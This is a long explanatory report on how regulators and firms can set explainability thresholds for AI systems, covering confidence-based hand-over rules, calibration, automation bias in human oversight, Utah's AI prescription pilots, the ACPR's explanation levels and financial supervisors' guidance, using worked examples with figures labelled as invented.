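| Testing | Results by group and condition | User studies or artificial tests of the method | Accuracy, and results for particular groups where appropriate |
| Known failures | Caveats | Assumptions, security weaknesses | Known or foreseeable circumstances that create risks |
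| Explanations | No section | Type, audience, faithfulness | Means of explaining outputs, where applicable |
| Expert intervention | No section | No section | Oversight measures, but no set point for handing over a case |

None of the three would produce all of the lender's notes. The Act comes closest, but it does not require a figure for how faithful an explanation is. Annex IV requires developers to describe their main design choices, including any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. That resembles CERNA's demand that developers identify the tension between performance and explainability. But the description goes into the file for the authorities, so a loan officer may never see it.

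Developers often leave out the most useful parts of a model's documentation. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. Most of those cards were voluntary, but official approval doesn't guarantee better records. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public summaries of 692 FDA-authorised medical devices with AI. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and about four in five did not report their ages. A hospital could not tell from a summary without these details whether anyone had tested the device on patients like its own.

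### How a rule for handing over cases works

Many models can report a confidence along with each output, usually as an estimated probability that the output is right. A simple intervention rule uses that number and a description of the cases the developer has tested:

hand over case x if c(x) < t, or if x lies outside the tested range

Here c(x) is the model's confidence about the case and t is a value the deployer sets. Suppose the lender's black box assesses 10,000 applications and gets 1,200 wrong. The next table sorts the applications by the model's confidence and shows how many mistakes officers would make if they decided the same applications without seeing the model's output. All figures are invented.

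| Model's confidence | Applications | Model's mistakes | Officers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 4,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 85% to 95% | 3,000 | 300 | 360 |
| 70% to 85% | 2,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Below 70% | 1,000 | 400 | 250 |

Officers do better than the model on the applications it is unsure about and worse on the rest. If an officer needs 20 minutes per application, the choice of t has these effects:

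| Hand over below | Applications for officers | Hours of work | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 333 | 1,050 |
| 85% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 95% | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,010 |
| Always | 10,000 | 3,333 | 1,310 |

Raising t from 70% to 85% prevents another 100 mistakes and adds 667 hours of work. Raising it again to 95% doubles the work and adds 60 mistakes, because officers then decide applications on which the model is more accurate. More human review is therefore not always safer. The lender could set separate values for approvals and refusals, since the two kinds of mistake harm different people.

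The second half of the rule is necessary because a model can be confident about a case unlike anything in its training data. If every past borrower was over 21, the model has no evidence about a 19-year-old applicant, but it may still report 97% confidence. The simplest safeguard is a list of limits, such as a minimum age and a maximum income. This list misses unusual combinations, such as the 50-year-old student in the ACPR's trial, whose age and occupation are each common. To catch those, the lender can measure how closely each applicant resembles the most similar past borrowers and refer anyone too different to an expert.

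### Why confidence must be calibrated

The tables assume that the model's confidence is calibrated, which means that among all the cases where it reports a confidence c, it is right in a share c of them:

P(output is right | confidence = c) = c

Suppose instead that the model is overconfident about the 2,000 applications on which it is right 80% of the time, and reports 90% confidence for each. With t at 85%, officers no longer see these applications. Total mistakes rise from 950 to 1,050, and the lender doesn't notice, because it relies on the reported confidences and expects 600 mistakes among the 9,000 applications it leaves to the model, when there are really 800.

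A developer can check calibration on records held back from training by grouping the outputs by confidence and counting how many in each group are right. If only 80% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right, the developer can adjust the reported confidence without retraining the model. This adjustment cannot separate easy cases from hard ones that received the same confidence, so the lender might have to raise the confidence threshold t and send both kinds of case to loan officers.

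A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 applicants with a confidence of about 90% are self-employed. If the model is right about 63% of them and 93% of the others, the average is 90%. The developer therefore has to check calibration for each group that the notes mention, and again when the applicants or the economy change.

### The expert's job

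In the worked example, the lender gains from handing over cases only because officers decide them well. If the officers accept the model's suggestion on all 3,000 applications below 85%, the number of mistakes goes back up to 1,200, and the lender has still paid for 1,000 hours of work.

An officer first needs to be competent in lending and to know how this model tends to fail. Enough time for each application is just as important. If the lender raises t from 70% to 85% without adding staff, each officer has less than 7 minutes per application instead of 20. The officer also needs information that the model did not have, such as an employment contract, because someone who sees only the same 40 details has little basis for a better decision. Finally, the officer needs the authority to overrule the model. A lender weakens that authority if it requires a written justification for every disagreement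 with the model but none for agreeing.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires that the system enable these people to understand its limits and to remain aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act does not specify how much time they must spend on each case.

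Whether a person is aware of their own over-reliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives this as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. A lender can prove that its officers attended a course, but not that they still thought about it after reviewing dozens of applications. A better test would be to add 50 applications with known wrong outputs to the officers' queue, without telling them, and count how many they correct. If they correct 15, the lender should assume that they miss most of the model's real mistakes too.

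### Following and rejecting a system's advice

*Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024) reviews the research on such mistakes for the CNIL. In one 2021 study, clinicians chose treatments for invented psychiatric patients. Those who saw a model's recommendations did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the model alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none.

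Another 2021 study suggests that deference to machines does not fully explain this. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, although people had written all of it. Doctors with more expertise rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Their diagnoses were still worse when the advice was bad, whatever its label. Barot suggests that the doctors followed bad advice partly because they saw it before forming their own opinion.

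If she is right, a lender should have officers record a decision before they see the model's output, much like the separate readings in the Swedish breast-cancer trial. This takes the officer longer than glancing at a suggestion. An officer who then sees a different output may still defer to it. Barot cites research in which people gave less weight to advice that contradicted their own view, but did not ignore it. The researchers concluded that people have the most to gain from such advice.

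People also reject good advice. In forecasting experiments from 2015, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high. Documentation that lists a model's failures might therefore lead officers to distrust the model where it is better than they are. The developer can reduce that risk by printing the officers' error rate next to the model's, as in the table of mistakes above.

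Another experiment Barot describes imitated the use of COMPAS. Participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that someone would reoffend and gave their own. They did worse than the algorithm and could not judge its performance or their own. A lender therefore can't rely on its officers' impressions of how well they supervise a model.

The aai-institute's *Human Oversight* recommends automated explanations to help people decide whether to use or disregard an output, as Article 14 requires. Heat maps did little to help clinicians resist biased advice, so a deployer should test whether explanations improve these decisions before relying on them. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone looks over its output.

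### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne. As ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports, an adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company describes three stages of review:

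| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

Published accounts of these stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage, daily checks in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, matches the company's on all three points. The binding version is the safety protocol attached to the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A pharmacist who wants to know whether anyone checked a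 prescription would do better to consult that protocol than a summary.

The pilot relies heavily on "outside the tested range" limits. The app can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known reason to avoid the medicine. The state calls these conditions hard stops. Patients can also ask for a physician at any time. According to the state, companies gain nothing under its agreements by referring fewer cases, which removes one reason to set the limits too loosely.

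To move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. A critical failure sends every prescription back to a physician for approval. Neither rule requires anyone to be able to explain how the app judged a photograph.

The conditions are better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but not for heart medicines. The last stage is weaker still. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reports of side effects would catch some of the errors the sample missed, but not a cream that had no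 effect.

The 95% target also has the weakness Barot describes. The physicians review a prescription the app has already written, so some of their agreement may come from over-reliance on the app. The company says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations before the pilot began. The state would learn more if the physicians in the first stage chose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

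An earlier Utah pilot shows why the exact wording of a condition matters. In the pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic refills prescriptions that a physician has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The original terms allowed the pilot to move to lighter review once pharmacies had filled 250 of its prescriptions in total. If 240 of those had been for blood pressure and 10 for depression, the AI could have started refilling antidepressants without prior review after only 10 antidepressant cases. The state has since changed the condition to require 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines.

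In both pilots, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later stages, when no physician may have seen it before it goes out. Nolla Health is barred from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. These conditions give an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but a physician who sees a wrong prescription a week after it goes out cannot stop it.

### Can documentation replace explanation?

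Documenting a system's limits can largely replace explaining its outputs when the aim is to prevent mistakes. A physician in Utah does not need to know why the app misjudges severe acne, as long as it reliably recognises severe acne and refers the patient. But the developer has to know about the failure, and a person or an automated check has to recognise such cases before the output takes effect.

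A model card can omit a failure because the developer doesn't know about it. In the pneumonia project, an honest card for the neural networks would have listed no failure involving asthma, so a hospital could have followed it exactly and still sent asthma patients home. The networks' confidence would not have helped either, because it could have been perfectly calibrated on the old records.

Documentation is even less useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. According to the lender's notes, the model treats unpaid leave as seasonal work. But an applicant who took unpaid leave can use that information only if they know the model classed their own income as seasonal, which they would learn from a local explanation. The general warnings on COMPAS reports were no more useful to defendants like Loomis.

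Expert intervention can go further than documentation here, because a person who decides a case from the file can give reasons for the decision. In the worked example, officers who decide the 3,000 applications below 85% without seeing the model's output could explain each decision. The other 7,000 applicants would still depend on the model, and some would get a confident refusal. If 1,500 did, sending those refusals to officers as well would take another 500 hours. By the figures above, officers make more mistakes than the model on such applications, so the lender would lose some accuracy in order to have a person explain each refusal.

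## Setting thresholds for each sector and use

Lenders will disagree about whether to give up some accuracy so that a person can explain each refusal. A supervisor that wants them all to meet one standard has to define levels of explanation and then decide which level each use requires.

### The ACPR's four levels

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) proposed a scale for the ACPR, the French supervisor, after a study of AI projects with a small group of financial firms. The last column of the table applies this scale to the lender's larger model.

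| Level | Question | How to answer it | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | Watch its outputs or read an information sheet | "The model estimates the risk of default from 40 details about income and debts" |
| 2. Justification | Why does it give this result? | Give simplified reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual | "With a steady income, we would have approved the loan" |
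| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Run explanation methods on the model and analyse its structure | Shapley values, and short rules that agree with the model on 95% of applications |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, all the data and the model's parameters | An auditor reruns the model and gets the same scores |

The levels describe explanations rather than models, so one model can support explanations at different levels. A decision tree can support a level-4 explanation that sets out every branch, or a level-1 explanation that states only which inputs the tree uses. The level-1 explanation is enough where the reader doesn't need the rest, or where the firm has to keep it secret.

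A higher level does not always bring more understanding. Telecom Paris quotes the ACPR as saying that replication aims to reproduce a model's behaviour identically, which may be possible for a neural network that nobody fully understands. An auditor could therefore reproduce a refusal exactly without learning the reason for it.

Dupont and colleagues then suggested a level for each reader of an explanation in several uses. This is most of their table:

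| Use | Reader | Main risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | Customer | Customer satisfaction | 1 |
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | Internal control | Operational, legal and financial | 2 |
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | Auditor | Operational, legal and financial | 3 |
| Pre-filling an insurance quote | Customer | Misinformation, discrimination | 2 |
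| Pre-filling an insurance quote | Internal control or auditor | Misinformation, discrimination | 3 |
| Calculating an insurer's or bank's solvency | Team that validates the model | Wrong solvency figure, legal | 4 |
| Calculating an insurer's or bank's solvency | Management that approves it | Wrong solvency figure, legal | 2 |
| Raising alerts for asset freezes | Analyst | None, if the analyst works as before | 1 |
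| Raising alerts for asset freezes | Auditor | Missed or false alerts, legal | 3 |

One system can therefore need three different levels at once. The table also shows that the ACPR had the insurer's risks in mind. A customer who asks for a quote gets level 2, partly because the law obliges insurers to tell buyers why a product suits them. A customer who thinks the insurer's offer for a burnt-down kitchen is too low gets level 1. The ACPR lists the risk in that case as customer satisfaction, which is the insurer's problem, rather than the customer being unable to afford the repairs.

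Telecom Paris similarly argued in August 2020 that the ACPR underestimated what people affected by an algorithm need. It added that judges would not feel bound by the scale. It also cited a Dutch ruling that people have a right to understand a model even if a human approves its recommendations.

Dupont and colleagues admit that a single number oversimplifies. They list seven qualities of an ideal explanation, including being accurate, concise, robust and actionable, and note that an explanation usually can't have all of them. Two explanations at the same level can differ on all seven.

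IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems such as robots, addresses the differences between readers more directly. It defines levels from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. A delivery robot could reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for passers-by, with each level's requirements written for that group. The ACPR applies the same four levels to everybody, which makes its levels easier to compare across groups. But its scale was not designed around customers, since the top level is a line-by-line review of code.

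Maxwell and Dumas's study for CERRE classifies explanations by audience, purpose and occasion instead of by level. Besides the four audiences, it distinguishes five purposes that European law gives explanations: letting people contest decisions, correcting imbalances of information, controlling a system's performance, evaluating its decisions, and making public administration transparent. It also distinguishes four occasions for explaining, from design and testing to investigations after the event. Together these make 80 combinations, too many for a supervisor to set a threshold for each. But the purposes are useful for checking a level that a supervisor has already chosen. For example, an insurer that gives its customer a level 1 explanation has to show how the customer could use it to contest an offer.

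### From context to level

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, set out a method for choosing the right explanation in three steps:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the people who run the system need explanations to operate it or get it certified.
2. Find out which technical tools are available, including post-hoc methods and models with explanation built in.
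3. Choose the global and local explanations, taking account of what they cost.

They illustrate the first step with a partly automated car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver has to take over, so she needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist. That warning would be useless to an investigator, who needs a detailed record of how the car processed the scene, and the record would be useless to the driver.

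The third step involves seven kinds of cost. Firms pay to design explanations and store records of decisions, and may have to delay product launches. An explanation can also reduce accuracy, reveal trade secrets, conflict with other aims such as security, or commit an organisation to a rule that doesn't suit later cases.

Some of these drawbacks affect the people explanations are supposed to help. European data-protection rules generally discourage airports from storing the results of automated face checks at the border. A traveller whom the gate wrongly turns away may then be unable to find out why, and nobody can use the results to test whether the system fails more often for people with darker skin. Storing the results would solve both problems, but the airport would then hold sensitive data about every passenger.

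Lost accuracy can also harm society. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1% to 2% of the world's GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money. Banks have given explainability as one reason for not using better detection systems. Even a small rise in detection could be worth a lot, so requiring full explainability here could mean giving up a large benefit. But a better detector can still freeze an innocent person's account, and that person needs a way to challenge the freeze.

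Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring a cost or benefit as low, medium or high when nobody can quantify it. The best explanation is the one whose total benefit to society most exceeds its total cost. They want regulators involved because the firms that buy and sell AI systems often ignore harms to other people.

### A rule with a floor

Their method can be turned into a rule for setting thresholds. For each use and each reader, compare the levels by

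balance(L) = H(L) − A(L) − C(L)

where H is the harm that an explanation at level L prevents, A is the harm from any accuracy the system loses, and C is the cost of producing the explanation. Moving up a level is worthwhile when the extra harm it prevents is greater than the extra loss of accuracy and the extra cost together.

The rule also needs a floor, F, for explanations that people have a right to. The regulator chooses the level with the highest balance among those at or above F, even if a lower level would save money. If no available explanation reaches F, the firm may not use the system for that purpose.

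Courts have in effect enforced such a floor on public bodies. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Houston teachers challenged the scores an algorithm gave them. The court held that the teachers needed access to the equations, source code and assumptions to exercise their right to due process, because they could not find an error in a score without replicating it. This access corresponds to level 4 on the ACPR's scale, but for the people affected as well as for an auditor.

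French law sets a minimum level of explanation for public bodies. On request, they must state how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, and its parameters and their weights in the person's case. France's Constitutional Council has also ruled that when an algorithm alone makes a decision, officials must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it works. A list of 10,700 weights would be detailed but not intelligible. Private firms have no such general duty, and Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a grocer need not explain why it has stopped selling a brand of crisps.

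### Four uses

**A loan refusal.** Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants a year, and each mistaken decision does €1,000 of harm, counting the applicant's losses as well as the lender's. It can keep its black box and give applicants a leaflet about it, or add a counterfactual to every refusal. It can also switch to the scorecard, which makes 100 more mistakes but lets a clerk reproduce every score. With counterfactuals, applicants find 90 errors in their records that would have led to wrong refusals, and with the scorecard they find 120. (All these figures are invented.)

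| Option | Harm prevented | Accuracy lost | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box and leaflet (level 1) | €0 | €0 | €1,000 | −€1,000 |
| Black box and counterfactuals (level 2) | €90,000 | €0 | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| Scorecard (level 4) | €120,000 | €100,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

The counterfactuals have the highest balance, but that depends on how much accuracy the scorecard loses. The two options break even when the scorecard makes 60 extra mistakes. If careful work on the scorecard reduced the accuracy gap from one percentage point to half a point, the lender should switch to it.

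The lender might choose differently if left to decide for itself. Suppose only €300 of each €1,000 falls on the lender, and the rest on applicants. The lender would then lose €13,000 with the counterfactuals, €4,000 with the scorecard and €1,000 with the leaflet, so it would choose the leaflet. Beaudouin and colleagues want regulators to close this gap between private and social costs.

The floor rules out level 1 for the lender, even if counterfactuals turn out to cost €200,000, because refused applicants in Europe and the United States are entitled to more than a leaflet.

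**A sepsis alarm.** A hospital has 500 patients a year who develop sepsis. A black-box alarm detects 420 of them, and a readable one detects 400. An alarm helps only if staff act on it, so the hospital runs a trial and measures how often they respond in time:

| Alarm | Patients detected | Share of alarms acted on | Patients treated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, no reasons | 420 | 70% | 294 |
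| Black box, showing the measurements behind the alarm | 420 | 80% | 336 |
| Readable model | 400 | 80% | 320 |

In this invented trial, the readable model helps more patients than the unexplained black box, even though it detects fewer. The explained black box does best, so the nurse's threshold should be level 2. If reasons had made no difference, as several experiments with clinicians have found, all three alarms would have had a 70% response rate. The unexplained black box would then have led to treatment for as many patients as the explained one, 14 more than the readable model, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on further testing.

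No level of explanation helps the 80 patients the black-box alarm misses, so the hospital also needs a minimum detection rate. Medical and aviation regulators already set similar requirements. The patient's need for reasons is easier to meet, because a doctor can explain the treatment from the blood tests.

**Film recommendations.** A bad film recommendation wastes an evening at worst. Beaudouin and colleagues use Netflix as an example of a service for which detailed explanations would cost more than they are worth, so a general description at level 1 is enough for viewers. More explanation is needed when people's income depends on a ranking. A marketplace seller who drops from the first page to the tenth may lose most of their customers. An EU regulation on online platforms requires marketplaces to give their sellers a reasoned description of the main parameters that determine their ranking.

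**A game opponent.** An explanation could prevent almost no harm here, so almost any drawback outweighs its benefit. Beaudouin and colleagues quote a similar example about a smart toaster, whose maker might abandon the feature if the toaster had to explain why it classified the bread as ready. Level 1 could be a line about the program's strength. A company that wants to teach chess may sell fuller explanations as a feature, but the threshold doesn't require them.

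| Use | Person affected | Staff who use the system | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | 2, as a right | 2 | 4 |
| Sepsis alarm | 2, from the doctor | 2, if a trial shows a benefit | 3, plus a minimum detection rate |
| Film recommendations | 1 for viewers | 1 | 1 |
| Game opponent | 1 | None | None |

The auditor's level for loans is high because an auditor has to check for discrimination across all applicants, and because replication takes little work if the lender has kept its code and data.

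### What financial supervisors accept in place of explanation

Supervisors have begun to discuss what a firm can offer when its model falls short of the explainability threshold. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, proposes a kind of waiver that would let a bank or insurer use such a model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and its shortfall in explainability is limited.

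The firm would have to compensate with safeguards such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, monitoring, better control of data, human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously affect customers or the firm's soundness, supervisors could require the firm to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it finds a flaw.

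To meet the condition about performance, a lender whose black box is one percentage point more accurate than an explainable model would need to test both on more than 2,000 loans. If the models disagreed about 500 of 10,000 loans and the black box was right about 300 of those, the lender could call its advantage unambiguous, because two equally accurate models would produce a gap that large only about once in 100,000 tests. Whether one point is also significant in practice depends on the harm the mistakes do, and a waiver would need to describe that harm.

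Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a different safeguard for models that determine a bank's regulatory capital, which it must hold against losses. A supervisor could allow a complex model only for some kinds of loan, or set a stricter floor under its results. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the bank's model gives a figure of €60 million. With a floor of 70% of the standard figure, the bank must hold €70 million, and with a floor of 85%, €85 million. The supervisor doesn't have to understand why the model's figure is so low, because the floor limits the damage if the model is wrong. A floor works for a sum of money, but a limit on a lender's total errors gives no comparable protection to an applicant who is refused a loan.

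They also report on a 2025 paper in which the International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system has a material effect on customers or solvency. An insurer can restrict itself to simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine its traditional models. If it deploys a complex system, it can add explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are too weak, it should consider a simpler model. If it still can't reach the level of explainability it wants, it should document other protections such as human oversight.

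The IAIS disagrees with the ACPR's table about decisions and disputes over claims. It regards transparency and explainability as especially important there, whereas the ACPR gave the customer level 1. The IAIS position is easier to defend, because a customer can't switch insurers for a fire that has already happened. The IAIS's example of an explanation is less helpful, because a driver learns that their premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on the type of vehicle and 20% on location, but not what would lower the price.

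The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, ties the rigour of a bank's checks on a model to the model's materiality, which depends on what the model is for and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. A bank may only need to list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, while a material one warrants thorough testing and review. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with two other banking agencies in April to replace a letter from 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

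SR 26-2 doesn't specify how explainable a model must be. If a bank can't usefully assess the theory behind a model, it may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions) as new and rapidly evolving. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems. A bank that scores loans with boosted trees therefore has guidance on testing them, but a bank that uses a language model to read and grade applications must devise its own tests. This means the guidance is least specific for the systems that are hardest to explain. Either bank must still give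 refused applicants specific reasons.

These texts are all flexible, which is particularly useful for explanations. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, compares rigid rules with flexible guidance and argues that guidance can make better use of methods that are individually unreliable. Under the 2011 letter, a bank could apply several explanation methods and treat each result as inconclusive evidence. Such evidence would not easily satisfy a rule that requires proof of compliance. But flexible guidance gives a refused applicant nothing to enforce, so it suits requirements above the floor better than the floor itself.

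### The AI Act's classes and dates

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four classes by risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The dates below come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Class | Examples | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Banned since February 2025 |
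| High risk, listed uses | Credit scoring, sorting CVs, marking exams | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, in regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Systems that generate text or images | Transparency rules apply since August 2026, with a later date for some older systems |
| Minimal or no risk | Most game opponents | No specific rules |

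The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed the original Act's dates for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows these harmonised standards can presume that a system complies with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

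The classes determine which duties apply but don't set how detailed an explanation must be. Credit scoring and exam marking are in the same class, though a student may need to see which answers lost marks and a borrower may need to know what would have changed the decision. The Act's right to an explanation and its documentation duties also leave the level of detail largely unspecified. Until there are more specific standards, each lender has to set its own level, subject to existing data-protection law.

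The July amendment gives sector law a larger role for products. A new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on some of the Act's requirements where product legislation already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt further acts on this. The threshold for a surgical robot might then come from medical device rules, whose regulators know more about surgery than a general AI authority does. But the levels of protection could be difficult to compare if one law protects patients through testing and the other through explanation.

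### What people prefer

Setting thresholds by use fits fairly well with what people say they want. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) cites UK citizens' juries, reported by van der Veer and colleagues in 2021, as evidence that priorities depend on the context. Accuracy may come first in health care, while accuracy and explainability may count equally in criminal justice. A patient mostly wants to get better, while a defendant wants a correct result but also has to be able to answer the case.

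In 2022, Nussberger and colleagues found that people considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, the same conditions made them favour accuracy. These findings are compatible, because people can want explanations more for important decisions and still be unwilling to accept more wrong decisions to get them.

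The findings support thresholds that rise with the stakes, as long as the explanations reduce accuracy only slightly. They are less useful for setting the minimum, because people asked about this trade-off seldom know whether they will get a wrong decision. Even if 95 people out of 100 would give up explanations for a more accurate system, the other five would still need a way to contest a refusal, and a right is meant to protect them from being outvoted.

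Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions, and considered a system that lacked either a liability, however transparent it was. They said that speed and cost decided whether a system was practical, and that how easy it was to understand affected whether staff trusted and used it. The sample is small, but if compliance generally comes before explanation, many firms will provide about as much explanation as the rules require, so it matters where regulators set the threshold.

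### Uses that do not fit one threshold

Thresholds have to be set for each use, because a single threshold for a whole sector would be wrong for most of it. In the ACPR's table, finance includes both an analyst who needs level 1 and a validation team that needs level 4. If the supervisor required level 4 everywhere, firms would pay for line-by-line reviews of systems that sort alerts. If it required level 1 everywhere, nobody could check the solvency figures. Sectors are still useful for deciding who sets the thresholds, since a banking supervisor knows what can go wrong with a loan.

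Uses also change after approval. Dupont and colleagues note that insurers who divide customers into groups in advance mainly need the division to be accurate. An insurer might later use the same groups to choose which policy to offer each person. Under EU rules, the offer must reflect the customer's needs and not their ability to pay, so the insurer would then have to explain why a person belongs to a group. This new use raises the explainability threshold even though the model is the same. A firm should therefore have to repeat the assessment whenever it gives a model a new task.

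Thresholds are harder to set for general-purpose models, because one language model can serve a bank, a hospital and a games company. Its developer can't foresee every use, and the bank can't see how the developer trained it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Applied literally, this rule would exclude every large language model, even for summarising minutes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect the lack of explainability to limit such models to low-risk activities.

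The explainability threshold applies to the lending decision, so a bank can use an unexplained model for a step whose output somebody checks. For example, a language model could read an applicant's payslips and bank statements and fill in the five details that the scorecard uses. An officer can check each figure against the documents without knowing how the model found it. The scorecard then makes the decision, which a clerk can explain completely. If the language model graded the application itself, the bank could not reliably explain the grade.

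### Misclassified uses and false precision

Firms usually classify their own uses, and they gain by choosing a low class. Under SR 26-2, for example, banks may judge a model immaterial. O'Shaughnessy warns of a conflict of interest when only developers use explanations, because they produce the information, evaluate it and decide what to do about it.

If meeting a threshold costs a lender €200,000 a year and an inspector has a 5% chance of discovering that the lender has avoided it, the penalty must exceed €4 million (200,000 ÷ 0.05) to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Fines of that size are rare for a paperwork error, so better detection may be more practical. For example, a lender might try to avoid the threshold by describing its score as advice that officers are free to ignore. An inspector can compare the scores with the decisions, and if officers followed 9,950 of 10,000 scores,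 the lender should have to meet the threshold for automated decisions.

Numbered levels can also seem more precise than they are. The ACPR's levels are ranked, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. An average level of 2.5 across a bank's models would be meaningless, since replicating a solvency model doesn't make up for an unexplained refusal. Two sets of simplified rules can both count as level 3 even if one agrees with the model on 95% of cases and the other on 70%. The euro amounts in the decision rule can also seem too precise. They are most useful for finding the point at which the answer changes, such as the 60 extra mistakes in the loan example, and then judging whether the true figure is likely to be above or below it.

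Maxwell and Dumas warn in their CERRE study that transparency rules can turn into box-ticking with no connection to what people understand. A regulator can reduce that risk by attaching a test to the level. For a refused loan, the whole threshold might read:

- **Level and reader:** level 2, for the applicant, with every refusal.
- **Faithfulness:** the lender has confirmed each counterfactual by rerunning the model that made the decision.
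- **Coverage:** the explanation mentions every detail that could have changed the result by itself.
- **Understanding:** in a trial with real applicants, at least 80% of those whose file contains an error can find it from the explanation.

None of these conditions requires a particular technique, which should help the threshold last. O'Shaughnessy describes a "pacing problem": learning algorithms and the methods for explaining them change faster than the rules. A regulation that required Shapley values would be out of date as soon as a better method appeared. The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit still works because it specifies what the applicant must receive. The accuracy lost by meeting a threshold will keep changing, as it did when foundation models for tables overtook boosted trees, so the regulator should recalculate the part above the floor every few years.
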